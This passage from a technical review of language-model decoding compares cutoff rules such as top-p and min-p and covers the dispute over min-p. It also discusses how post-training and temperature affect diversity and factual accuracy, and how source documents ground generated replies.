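The judge's mistakes could also make the ranking look worse than it is. The judge agreed with human labels on 81% of 100 texts. If a perfect ranking of 1,000 tokens had the 100 acceptable ones on top, a judge that got 19% of labels wrong at random would approve 81 of the top 100 and 171 of the other 900. The correct cutoff would appear to have a precision of 81% and a recall of only 32%. Examples like "Ineeded" show that some of the disorder is real, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Replacing the greedy continuations with ten sampled ones hardly changed the curves, so the choice of continuation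 matters less.

Across nine sizes of Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3, the overall balance of precision and recall improved only slightly with size. With precision fixed at 0.8, recall stayed low and did not rise steadily with size. These averages come from only three positions and prompts, which is too few to rule out a clearer trend.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues also tested what a decoder could gain from knowing which tokens are acceptable. This "oracle" decoder sampled the first two tokens only from those the judge had approved, then generated the rest as usual. They ran the other decoding rules at the temperature and cutoff that gave the most diversity with a validity of at least 0.8. They measured diversity of meaning as the average distance between vectors that represent the texts.

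| Rule | Diversity of meaning | Self-BLEU (lower is more diverse) |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle for two tokens | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Top-k | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Min-p | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Top-p | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| No cutoff | 0.25 | 0.86 |

The oracle came first on both measures, although it controlled only two tokens. Its lead over top-k is small compared with the reported spreads, which are about 0.15 for diversity of meaning. The setup suggests the oracle drew evenly from the approved tokens. If so, it corrected the shape of the distribution as well as the order, so its lead cannot be due to order alone.

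### Random digits and US states

Tasks with a known list of right answers need no judge. Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked models for random sequences of digits, where all sequences are acceptable and should be equally likely. They used the model's probability for each sequence to calculate validity and diversity exactly at every temperature.

In Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a few three-digit sequences were orders of magnitude more probable than most others. Raising the temperature made the rare sequences more likely, but the probability of invalid output grew faster. This trade-off got worse as the sequences grew from two digits to four, as the theorem about temperature predicts, and was worse still when the prompt put a condition on the sum of the digits.

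A different oracle separates the two faults. At each step it is given the number of acceptable next tokens, but not which tokens they are, and it keeps that many from the top of the ranking. If the ranking places every acceptable token above every unacceptable one, this removes exactly the unacceptable tokens.

When Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had to name a random US state, the oracle scored 1 on both validity and diversity, the ideal point. The model had ranked the states above everything else, and the ordinary rules failed only because they cut in the wrong place. Top-k keeps a fixed number of tokens and top-p keeps a roughly fixed share of the probability, but the number of good tokens and their share of the probability change from one step to the next. After "New", for example, only four continuations are valid.

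For digits without a condition, the oracle also came close to the ideal in many cases. It did not when the sum of the digits was restricted, so in that task the models must have ranked some wrong digits above right ones. For example, if three digits may add up to at most 10 and the first two are 7 and 2, only 0 and 1 can follow. If a model ranks 5 above 0, any cutoff that keeps 0 also keeps 5.

### Which cutoff rule cuts in the right place?

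In *Balancing Diversity and Risk in LLM Sampling*, Zhou, Keuper and Fritz (2024) compared cutoff rules by where they cut the list of possible next words. They arranged sentences from 6.5 million Wikipedia articles into a tree that links each sentence opening to every word that follows it in those articles. For each of 593 openings, the ideal cutoff is the strictest one that keeps all of those words.

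*Recall* here is the number of tokens a rule keeps divided by the ideal number, capped at 1. *Risk* is the number of tokens it keeps beyond the ideal, divided by the ideal number. If the ideal is 40 tokens, a rule that keeps 20 has a recall of 0.5 and a risk of 0, and a rule that keeps 100 has a recall of 1 and a risk of 1.5. Zhou and colleagues tuned every rule to the same average risk so that no rule would win just because someone chose its setting more carefully. The table shows Llama 3 70B at an average risk of 5.

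| Rule | How it sets the cutoff | Average recall | Instability of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive sampling | Keeps entropy close to its original value | 0.353 | 0.787 |
| Mirostat | Steers the text towards a target perplexity | 0.332 | 0.708 |
| Top-k, k = 60 | Fixed number of tokens | 0.295 | 0.581 |
| Eta sampling | Minimum probability that depends on entropy | 0.295 | 2.231 |
| Top-p, p = 0.758 | Fixed share of the probability | 0.237 | 2.386 |

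Top-p came last, behind even top-k, which keeps a fixed number of tokens. This is surprising because people usually favor top-p for adapting to the context. Its high instability suggests that it adapts too much. Where the probabilities are flat, it keeps a very large number of tokens, so $p$ has to be set low to hold the average risk down, and it then excludes good words elsewhere. Top-k also beat top-p in Banayeeanzade and colleagues' comparison of open-ended texts.

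The method counts every token above the ideal cutoff as harmless, on the assumption that most bad tokens are in the tail, so it cannot detect the failures of order that Banayeeanzade and colleagues describe. It also counts tokens without weighting them by how often a decoder would draw them, which puts top-p at a disadvantage because most of its surplus tokens are improbable. The ranking did not carry over to other tasks. On school mathematics with Llama 2 7B, Mirostat had the lowest accuracy at all three levels of risk.

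### The dispute over min-p

Zhou and colleagues did not test min-p, a newer rule from Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*. It keeps a token if its probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's:

$$Q(v)\ge p_{\min}\cdot\max_u Q(u)$$

Nguyen and colleagues recommend a fraction between 0.05 and 0.1. In their example, the model predicts the next word in a sentence that describes a rainbow as the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something. It gives "light" a probability of 98.3%, which a temperature of 3 lowers to 34.4%. Top-p at 0.9 removes so little of the tail that "light" rises only to 38.2%. Min-p keeps only "light", at 80.9%, and "sunlight", at 19.1%.

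Min-p also does well in the example with 1,000 bad tokens. At a temperature of 2, top-p at 0.9 keeps about 885 of them, while min-p at 0.1 keeps only the three good tokens, giving 100% validity and a diversity of 0.93. Min-p can still fail at higher temperatures, because raising the temperature shrinks the gaps between token probabilities before min-p compares them. At a temperature of 3, min-p at 0.05 would let in all 1,000 bad tokens.

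Nguyen and colleagues claimed that min-p improves both quality and diversity, especially at high temperatures. The table shows Mistral 7B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Temperature | No cutoff | Top-p | Min-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 29.6% | 36.1% | 35.2% |
| 1 | 17.5% | 27.7% | 30.9% |
| 1.5 | 0.0% | 0.7% | 18.4% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.2% |

Min-p has a large advantage at a temperature of 1.5, but its score of 18.4% is less than half the 39.4% that greedy decoding achieves on the same problems. On graduate-level science questions at a temperature of 2, min-p scored 26.3% and top-p scored 6.5%. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. Min-p kept the model answering at high temperatures, but on these questions its answers were only about as accurate as guessing.

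ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, chose the paper for an oral presentation in 2025. In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) then reanalysed the paper's evidence and concluded that it did not support the claims.

Schaeffer and colleagues first re-examined a study in which 54 people rated stories by Llama 3 70B. The paper had left out the scores for plain sampling, a third of the data. It had also pooled all settings, including top-p at 0.1, in one statistical test. That setting is close to greedy decoding and received very low ratings for diversity. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared min-p with plain sampling and with ordinary top-p, separately for quality and diversity at three temperatures. Min-p was significantly better in five of these 12 comparisons, but in only one after correction for the number of tests.

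This shows that the evidence was weak, not that min-p has no effect. In the published table, min-p has the highest average in all six combinations of temperature and measure, though often by very little. At temperature 1, its quality score is 8.02, compared with 7.96 for plain sampling and 7.67 for top-p. All participants read the same three stories for each setting, so even a significant difference might be due to those particular stories.

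In response, Nguyen and colleagues added the missing scores and withdrew a claim that 54,000 software projects used min-p, which they had based on a search with many false positives. They also explained that the software in the first study applied temperature after the cutoff, which weakens any cutoff rule at high temperatures. They ran a second study that reversed the order and used new participants, longer stories and more reasonable settings for top-p, and they said it confirmed the original findings. Schaeffer and colleagues argued from the same data that min-p led only at high temperatures, where its own scores for quality and diversity were lower than at more moderate settings, so a user who wants the best stories would have no reason to choose those conditions.

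Schaeffer and colleagues ran a much larger test on mathematics, with 31 temperatures and up to six cutoff values for each rule. They compared the best score each rule reached after the same number of tries. Min-p was mostly indistinguishable from the other rules, and with the standard prompt format it did better in only two of 12 models.

These results are compatible with the table for Mistral 7B because the two comparisons measure different things. Nguyen and colleagues test which rule works best at a fixed high temperature. Schaeffer and colleagues compare the rules with each at its best temperature, so how well a rule works at a bad temperature doesn't count.

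In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, La Rosa (2026) tested thirteen open models on school mathematics problems and ten-option multiple-choice questions at temperatures of 0.7, 1 and 1.3. On the multiple-choice questions, six models lost 17 to 38 percentage points between 0.7 and 1.3, and the other seven lost at most 10. In six of the more robust models, no cutoff rule improved on plain sampling at 0.7 or 1. The largest of 96 differences was 3.3 points, but with 50 questions per task, a gain of up to 9 points can't be ruled out. In the fragile models that La Rosa tested with cutoffs, every rule raised accuracy at 1.3, and the best one brought it within six points of its level at 0.7.

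Cutoff rules thus offset the harm from a high temperature, but they help little at the temperatures most systems use. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) introduces a rule that keeps the same tokens at every temperature. According to La Rosa, the rule's advantage on mathematics also appears only above a temperature of 2.

A high temperature with a cutoff may still be worthwhile when a system makes many attempts and needs only some of them to succeed. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) notes that min-p can only remove diversity, so the temperature has to add it first. With min-p, the small model Qwen3-0.6B did better at a temperature of 2 than at 1.5, whether it had one attempt per question or 64. La Rosa measured only accuracy and did not test for such gains.

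### From acceptable to true

La Rosa's results also indicate that cutoffs mainly remove gibberish, which comes from the tail of the distribution. As the temperature rose, the fragile models lost accuracy because many more of their outputs ran to the length limit or never stated an answer. They did not give more wrong answers. A plausible falsehood usually ranks much higher than gibberish, so a cutoff can keep it. For example, if "Titan" has a probability of 0.8 and the wrong answer, "Rhea", has 0.2, both min-p at 0.1 and top-p at 0.9 keep "Rhea".

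When the most probable answer is a misconception, reducing the randomness makes the model repeat it more often. Zhou and colleagues' results on TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions fit this pattern. GPT-2 XL scored 33.8% with greedy decoding and 42.1% with plain sampling. At the lowest level of risk, all five cutoff rules did worse than plain sampling.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues' experiments barely test such cases. They instructed their judge to check facts, but stories and jokes contain few, and any US state is a correct answer to a request for a random one. On factual prompts, the judge would need to have the correct answer itself. In the story experiment, the same model wrote and judged the texts, so it would probably accept its own factual errors. Banayeeanzade and colleagues suggest that future decoders use a separate signal of validity in addition to the ranking, but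 they did not build such a decoder.

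## What temperature does in current chat models

When asked for a random city, GPT-5.5 nearly always names Valparaíso. A model that matched its training text, which is the goal of maximum-likelihood training, would spread its answers over many more cities. Chat models have also gone through post-training, which adjusts them to get a high reward rather than to match text.

A common form of post-training maximises the average reward $r(y)$ minus a penalty for moving away from the original model $Q$:

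$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,D(\pi\,\|\,Q)\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \pi(y)=\frac{Q(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Here $\pi$ is the new model, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the output with the highest reward. Even with the penalty, small preferences have large effects. Suppose a model continues "The tea is" with "hot" 80% of the time and "cold" 20%, and the reward for "hot" is higher by 1. With $\beta=0.5$, the new model writes "hot" 97% of the time, although both words were acceptable.

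### Random numbers, games and poems

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four post-trained versions, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. One version was trained only to imitate example answers, and the other three were also trained on preferences or rewards.

The simplest task was to give a random whole number from 0 to 10. Across 1,500 valid answers per model, the base model's numbers were spread fairly evenly, with 7 slightly more common than the rest. The post-trained versions gave 7 far more often than other numbers, and their answers deviated from an even spread by roughly ten times as much or more. Llama-Instruct, Meta's own post-trained version, answered 7 most of the time.

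Raising the temperature did not undo this. West and Potts raised it for the 8-billion-parameter models, up to 3, until next-token entropy was at least as high as in the base model. The numbers were still less evenly distributed than the base model's. Much of the added entropy came from tokens that were not valid answers, as one would expect given the long tail of unlikely tokens.

Predictability is a disadvantage in games. In rock-paper-scissors, the models played 500 games of ten rounds against a program that had access to their probabilities and countered the most likely move. The 70-billion-parameter base model lost 49% of rounds and Llama-Instruct lost 67%. In a hiding game, the base model escaped 76% of the time and Llama-Instruct 31%. A player choosing hiding places completely at random would have escaped about 86% of the time.

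The third task was writing four-line poems, which people compared in pairs. Each of the four topics had five poems from the base model and five from each of two post-trained models. A base-model poem won for originality on all four topics, but none won for pleasantness and only one won for overall preference. Across the poems, preference correlated with pleasantness at 0.34 and with originality at −0.08. Training on such preferences would therefore favour pleasant poems over original ones, though four topics are too few to be sure.

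### Similar answers from different models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested 25 models on 100 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot. They had each model answer each request 50 times at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. They then converted the answers to vectors that represent meaning and measured the similarity of every pair, where 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8.

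Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. At a temperature of 2 with min-p at 0.1, fewer answers were nearly identical, but 61% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

Jiang and colleagues also collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers. Scores from automatic reward models correlated less with the average human rating when the answers were of similar quality. This could add to the narrowing, because post-training would then favour one of several answers that people like equally. But correlations tend to fall when a sample covers a smaller range, so some of the drop would probably occur even with a good reward model.

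In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that the similarity scores lack a fair comparison. *Artificial Hivemind* compares answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which differ in topic and vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They separated the ideas in two ways, with a language model's labels and with automatic clustering.

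| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (labels) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same request, different ideas (clusters) | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same request, all pairs, min-p at temperature 2 | – | 61% |

A score above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers share an idea. But the original pairs score above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so part of the effect remains.

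The labels also show how concentrated the ideas are. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers included a river, compared with 90.2% of the answers from 43 of the original study's models. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and the river is also an old and common human metaphor for it. Neither study has a usable set of human answers to the same requests, so neither can show that the models are less varied than people.

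### Counting only the good outputs

Post-training looks better when bad outputs don't count towards diversity. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, gave models 108 programming tasks that described the input but left open what the program should do with it. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input. Two valid programs counted as the same if they gave the same results on all the inputs, however different their code.

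One version of their measure, *effective semantic diversity*, is the number of distinct valid programs divided by the number of attempts. Suppose a base model and a post-trained model each make 32 attempts. The base model writes 8 valid programs, all different, and the post-trained model writes 28, of which 14 are different. The base model scores 8/32, or 25%, and the post-trained model scores 14/32, or 44%, even though only the post-trained model has duplicates among its valid programs.

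Models trained on preferences or rewards had higher effective diversity than both base models and models trained only to imitate example answers. Among valid programs alone, the preference-trained models repeated themselves more than the imitation-trained ones, but they wrote so many more valid programs that their effective diversity was still higher. Preference-trained models also had the highest effective diversity on 100 story prompts, where a language model judged quality and similarity. On an ordinary similarity measure without a quality requirement, they ranked below the base models.

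The statistical comparisons for programs used a different version of the measure, which averages over pairs of programs. Shypula and colleagues define it so that a working program and a crashing one count as different. A model that wrote 16 identical working programs and 16 broken ones would score 0.52, so this version does not fully exclude bad outputs. The story measure avoids this problem by multiplying the difference between two stories by the quality of both.

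The results of West and Potts are compatible with this. Nearly all the models' random numbers were valid, so post-training could do little to improve validity, and its only visible effect was to reduce variety. A base model's programs often fail, so post-training has much more room to improve them. Neither study tested factual accuracy, and a program counted as valid if it ran.

### Measuring the gap to the training data

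Even before post-training, models may produce somewhat less varied text than they were trained on. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, tested OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo, whose training texts are public. They took short openings from those texts and compared the actual continuations with those the models generated.

The quantity they wanted is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about a continuation $Y$ that remains once the opening $X$ is known:

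$$H(Y\mid X)=H(X,Y)-H(X)$$

The data usually contain only one continuation for a given opening, so counting alternatives separately for each opening is impossible. Wu and Farnia instead build a table of the similarities between all $n$ samples, divide it by $n$, and calculate the entropy of its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which add up to 1:

$$H=-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i$$

If all samples are identical, one eigenvalue is 1 and the entropy is 0. If no two samples are similar, every eigenvalue is $1/n$ and the entropy is $\log n$. For $H(X,Y)$, two samples count as similar only if their openings are similar and their continuations are too. The exponential of the difference gives an effective number of continuations, as in the table.

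| Source of the continuation | OLMo | Pythia | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 338.6 | 262.6 | 260.0 |
| Plain sampling | 297.3 | 241.8 | 238.5 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 287.3 | 232.2 | 229.6 |
| Greedy decoding | 218.9 | 176.4 | 179.4 |

Plain sampling fell 8% to 12% short of the data. This doesn't necessarily contradict Garces Arias and colleagues' finding that plain sampling matches human text in n-gram diversity, because the two measures differ and these continuations were only a few tokens long. Context also matters, since a model given only a few tokens lacks the earlier text that may have shaped the real continuation. With openings of 32 tokens and continuations of 16, OLMo's shortfall was only about 1.5%.

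A temperature of about 1.9 raised OLMo's conditional entropy to that of its data, but the resulting text was a poorer match for the data. The table gives *precision*, the share of the output that falls in the region the real continuations occupy, and the output's average negative log-probability under a separate language model, where higher values mean less predictable text.

| Source of the continuation | Precision | Negative log-probability |
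|---|---|---|
| Training data | 1.000 | 4.68 |
| Temperature of about 1.9 | 0.930 | 4.94 |
| Reweighting | 0.979 | 3.71 |

Wu and Farnia propose *reweighting* as an alternative. The model writes several continuations of each opening, ten in their main test, and each starts with the same weight. An algorithm then shifts weight towards the less common kinds of continuation, which raises the conditional entropy while keeping the weighted collection close to the original. The total weight of each opening stays fixed. Unlike raising the temperature, reweighting cannot introduce improbable words that the model did not already produce.

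In one example, the model completed "A vibrant city in Northern America is" 1,000 times. Reweighting lowered Vancouver's share from 19.8% to 13.7% and raised Miami's from 1.8% to 4.6%, and the effective number of different completions rose from 13.3 to 17.3.

Human text is not the most predictable text, as the GPT-2 experiments showed, so text that matches the data well should have a negative log-probability close to the data's 4.68. Text sampled with temperature is 0.26 above that value and reweighted text is 0.97 below it, although Wu and Farnia count the low figure as a success. Reweighting also added only modest variety, raising the effective number by about 3%, from 366 to 377, in the main test with OLMo. Its higher precision is therefore the better argument for it, though precision measures how closely text resembles the data, not whether it is true.

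### Temperature and factual recall

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, asked models without web search 1,094 questions for which reliable sources give different answers. For example, Mother Teresa's birth date appears as both August 26 and August 27, 1910. Recall is complete if a model gives every documented answer and no wrong ones, and it fails if the model gives no documented answer or adds a wrong one.

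In four open models, Pan and colleagues changed only the temperature.

| Model | Complete, T = 0 | Complete, T = 1 | Failed, T = 0 | Failed, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 15.8% | 16.0% | 26.7% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 20.9% | 20.7% | 22.7% | 23.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 22.5% | 22.7% | 23.0% | 24.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 11.3% | 11.8% | 30.4% | 29.5% |

Complete recall changed by less than half a percentage point in every model, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The failure rate rose slightly with temperature in three models and fell in Gemma. By comparison, letting GPT-OSS-120B reason before answering raised its complete recall by 12.9 points. The Qwen and Gemma models normally run with cutoff rules, which the test left in place, so their results are weaker evidence about the effect of temperature alone. GPT-OSS-120B, which normally has no top-p cutoff, had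 the largest change in failure rate, but it was only 1.4 points.

Claude Opus 4.5 also hallucinates at nearly the same rate at temperatures 0 and 1. Together, these results suggest that changing the temperature within this range has little effect on the accuracy of well-trained chat models.

*The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Renze and Guven, 2024) reported a similar result for multiple-choice problems. The study tested nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 100 questions from science, law, medicine and other fields, with ten attempts at each. Accuracy did not change significantly between temperatures of 0 and 1 for any model. Most models did decline slightly, and 100 questions could be too few to detect a small effect, but GPT-3.5 also showed no significant change on a larger set of 1,000 questions.

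At temperatures above 1, GPT-3.5 deteriorated quickly, and by 1.6 its text was incoherent and its accuracy was zero. On two of the ten exams, a problem that GPT-3.5 always got right or always got wrong at temperature 0 could have mixed results at higher temperatures, even though the average over all problems stayed similar.

A third study, *Auxiliary-Hyperparameter-Free Sampling* (Cai, Lin and colleagues, 2025), did find harm within the usual range. Cai and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. At a temperature of 0.5, every sampling method already scored above 93% for diversity. Higher temperatures barely raised that score and clearly lowered accuracy. Cai and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and diversity depends on the task.

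Cai and colleagues' diversity score measures repeated n-grams, so it can rise little once a text stops repeating itself, and it could miss new lines of reasoning. The model may matter as well as the task. Qwen2.5-7B is the name of a base model, and they gave it worked examples, as researchers usually do with base models.

### Why sharp probabilities respond so little

The effect of temperature on accuracy depends on how sharp the probabilities already are. Suppose a model gives the right answer the higher probability on 60 of 100 questions, each with two possible answers. The table compares a model that gives its top answer a probability of 0.7 with one that gives it 0.99.

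| Temperature | Correct answers, preferred answer at 0.7 | Correct answers, preferred answer at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 54 | 59.8 |
| 2 | 52.1 | 58.2 |

The first model loses six correct answers between temperatures 0 and 1, and the second loses almost none. This would explain why sampling damaged factuality so much in base models but barely affects it in current chat models. It also fits Shi and colleagues' results, in which decoding methods differed little in factuality once post-training had cut the entropy.

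The sharp model contains no more knowledge. It gets the other 40 questions wrong nearly every time, at temperature 0 as well as at 1, so lowering the temperature prevents very few of its errors. Post-training may even reinforce such mistakes if it rewards confident guesses. The same sharpness makes the model repeat the same metaphor or number at ordinary temperatures. To get more variety, a user has to raise the temperature so far that words from the unlikely tail of the distribution start to appear.

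This explanation is plausible but not established. Neither Pan and colleagues nor Renze and Guven reported how sharp their models' probabilities were. Real answers also take many tokens, and a reasoning model can reach the same answer by different routes, which would keep its accuracy stable even if individual steps varied.

### Asking for variety in the prompt

A prompt can change which answers are probable, rather than flattening all the probabilities as a higher temperature does. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of "Write a metaphor about" a topic, on 12 topics and 15 models, with the temperature fixed at 1. In one, they told the model to act as a poet who avoids clichés, and in another, to think of the metaphor most language models would produce and then choose something else.

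All five rewordings increased the spread of the answers' meaning vectors. With the strongest rewordings, the share of the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a language model could classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant, and the share of answers the model couldn't classify roughly doubled. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether the new metaphors were any good, and metaphors contain little that can be fact-checked.

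The result still matters for who can fix the problem. Schaeffer and colleagues quote *Artificial Hivemind* as concluding that the solution must come from training. Another version of that paper makes a weaker claim, that training is one part of a broader approach that also includes changes to decoding.

Users can also ask for several answers at once. When West and Potts asked for ten random numbers from 0 to 10 in one response, three of the four post-trained 70-billion-parameter models used the numbers more evenly than the base model did, largely by avoiding repeats. A truly random list like this has no repeats only about once in 650 attempts, but every post-trained model produced lists without repeats more often than any other kind. Avoiding repeats makes the numbers less random, but it is useful in a list of story ideas.

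*Verbalized Sampling*, a prompting method from 2025, asks the model for a list of answers with a probability for each. Such lists suit open-ended tasks. If a question has only one right answer, at least four of five different answers are wrong, and the user has to rely on the model's stated probabilities to judge which, if any, is right.

### Recommended temperature settings

People who run an open model on their own computers can set any temperature. Pan and colleagues followed recommended settings in 2026, and the recommended temperature was often 1. Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 combine that temperature with a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k limit of 20 or 64 tokens. GPT-OSS uses no top-p cutoff, and OLMo 3 uses a temperature of 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95.

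The company behind a closed model decides which settings to offer. According to Renze and Guven, OpenAI let developers set GPT-3.5's temperature between 0 and 1, with 0.7 as the default. For GPT-4 it extended the range to 2 and raised the default to 1, without explaining either change. Renze and Guven recommend 0 for problem solving, mainly because it makes results easier to reproduce.

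## Adding source documents or an answer checker

A decoding rule that uses only a model's probabilities treats a confident mistake the same as a confident correct answer. Even a rule that uses the model's internal activations can't supply a fact the model never learned. The missing information has to come from outside the model. A system can give the model a document that contains the answer, or it can generate many answers and test them.

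### A dialogue model that reads web pages

Many Reddit discussions start from a link to a news story or a Wikipedia article. In *Conversing by Reading*, Qin, Galley and colleagues (2019) collected 2.8 million turns from such discussions, together with the linked pages. They wanted a dialogue model to produce replies with more content than the generic ones of earlier systems.

Qin and colleagues adapted a reading-comprehension network, which normally takes a question and a passage and finds the answer in the passage. They gave it the conversation in place of the question and the linked web page in place of the passage. The network compares the words of the page with those of the conversation to find the relevant parts, which a generator uses to write a free-form reply. Because people often reply without using the linked page, the researchers also tried giving more weight in training to replies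 that overlap with it.

The table includes two measures of how much a reply uses the page. Both count content words that appear in the reply and on the page but not earlier in the conversation. *Precision* divides this count by the number of content words in the reply, and *recall* divides it by the number on the page. All the models used top-k sampling with $k=20$, so the decoding rule cannot explain the differences.

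| Source of the replies | BLEU | Precision | Recall | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence-to-sequence model, no page | 1.09% | 1.20% | 0.05% | 0.174 |
| Earlier model with access to the page | 1.10% | 1.25% | 0.06% | 0.226 |
| New model, page withheld | 1.20% | 1.68% | 0.08% | 0.219 |
| New model with the page | 1.43% | 2.44% | 0.13% | 0.258 |
| The same with weighted training | 1.38% | 3.39% | 0.20% | 0.283 |
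| Human | 3.13% | 2.89% | 0.45% | 0.670 |

Together, the page and the weighting raised distinct-2 from 0.219 to 0.283, closing about a seventh of the gap to human replies, and doubled precision. The model without the page scored 1.68% through chance matches.

The best model took a larger share of its content words from the page than people did, but its recall was less than half of theirs. These figures imply that human replies contained about 2.6 times as many content words as the model's, although they were only about a fifth longer. The model's replies still consisted largely of function words.

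Judges compared the relevance and informativeness of replies for 1,000 conversations. They preferred the best model over the sequence-to-sequence model in 44% of judgments, and the sequence-to-sequence model in 30%. When they compared the best model's replies with human replies, they preferred the model's in 30% of judgments and the human ones in 53%. The best model's lead over the version without weighting was not statistically significant.

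The judges did not rate whether replies were true. In one example, the page states that Steve Jobs *was* the chief executive of Apple, and the model replies, "So he's the CEO of Apple." Qin and colleagues present this reply as clearly grounded in the article. It uses the right words from the page but is false, because Jobs died in 2011, years before the conversations in the 2017 test set.

### Control phrases

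Wu, Galley and colleagues (2020) write in *A Controllable Model of Grounded Response Generation* that trying to make replies more informative, without adding anything else, makes them less factually accurate. (This Wu is not the one who compared dialogue with translation.) They add that replies based on a source document alone may be accurate but vague or irrelevant, because a long page doesn't determine which of its facts the reply should mention.

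Their remedy is a *control phrase*, a few words that the reply should be about. For example, if a user types "Damien", the system uses the document to write a full reply about Damien. The model receives the conversation, the phrase and only the sentences of the document that contain the phrase.

In one of their examples, the document is a short biography of a researcher called Sam, who studied in China, Hong Kong, Tokyo and Toronto. The model has to continue "Sam just graduated from University of". Without the document, it gives roughly equal probabilities to well-known American states. With the document, places from Sam's biography rise in the ranking, and adding the control phrase "Canada" helps the model pick the intended one. Changing the temperature could not have done this, because it never changes the ranking.

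For training and testing, Wu and colleagues used informative phrases of up to five words that appeared in both the document and the human reply. Their model was the smallest GPT-2, further trained on Reddit conversations.

| Input besides the conversation | BLEU | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.55% | 4.9% |
| Document | 0.67% | 7.5% |
| Control phrase | 2.65% | 10.7% |
| Control phrase and matching sentences | 3.22% | 11.3% |

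All four versions used greedy decoding, so diversity more than doubled without any randomness. The trade-off did shift, but by less than the table shows, because the control phrases come from the same human reply that BLEU uses for comparison, which gives away part of the answer.

A fairer test used control phrases that a program predicted from the conversation and the document. The full system's BLEU score was then no higher than that of the model without a document. Human judges still found the full system's reply more informative and relevant in 32% of comparisons, against 20% to 21% for the other model. When both systems had a control phrase, the judges found the one with the document more consistent with the document in 38% of cases and less consistent in 31%. That is a modest gain in accuracy for a system that had the relevant sentences in its input.

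Some replies copy the source without adding anything. In a conversation about Japanese scientists naming a new element, the control phrase was "periodic table", and the document called the table "a great legacy in chemistry". The model replied that it was "pretty sure" the periodic table was a great legacy in chemistry. This reply is faithful to the document but almost as bland as "I don't know".

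### Lowering the temperature where the source matters

A model with a source document still has to sample if its outputs are to vary, and sampling can depart from the source. Chang, Reitter and colleagues (2023), in *KL-Divergence Guided Temperature Sampling*, describe a trade-off between diversity and *attribution*, which is whether the source supports the output. (This is a different Chang from the one who developed REAL sampling.)

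Their method runs the model twice at each step, once with the source in its input and once without. If the two predictions are similar, the source has little bearing on the next word, so randomness should do little harm to attribution. If they differ a lot, the method lowers the temperature. *Characterizing Tradeoffs in Language Model Decoding with Informational Interpretations* (Chang, Cohen and Sung, 2023) gives the formula, which Luo and colleagues later used to compare layers of a single model. The temperature is $T_0$ if the two predictions are identical, and it halves each time the KL divergence $D(P_+\|P_-)$ grows by $\sigma$, where $P_+$ is the prediction with the source and $P_-$ is the prediction without it.

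The table applies the formula with $T_0=1$ and $\sigma=0.5$ to a question about Saturn's largest moon, with a source that correctly names Titan.

| Situation | Options | Without source | With source | Temperature | Final probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening word | "Titan" / "The" | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.55 / 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.55 / 0.45 |
| Source changes the answer | "Titan" / "Rhea" | 0.20 / 0.80 | 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.99 / 0.01 |
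| Source changes nothing | "Titan" / "Rhea" | 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.80 / 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.80 / 0.20 |
| Source has too little influence | "Titan" / "Rhea" | 0.10 / 0.90 | 0.40 / 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.35 / 0.65 |

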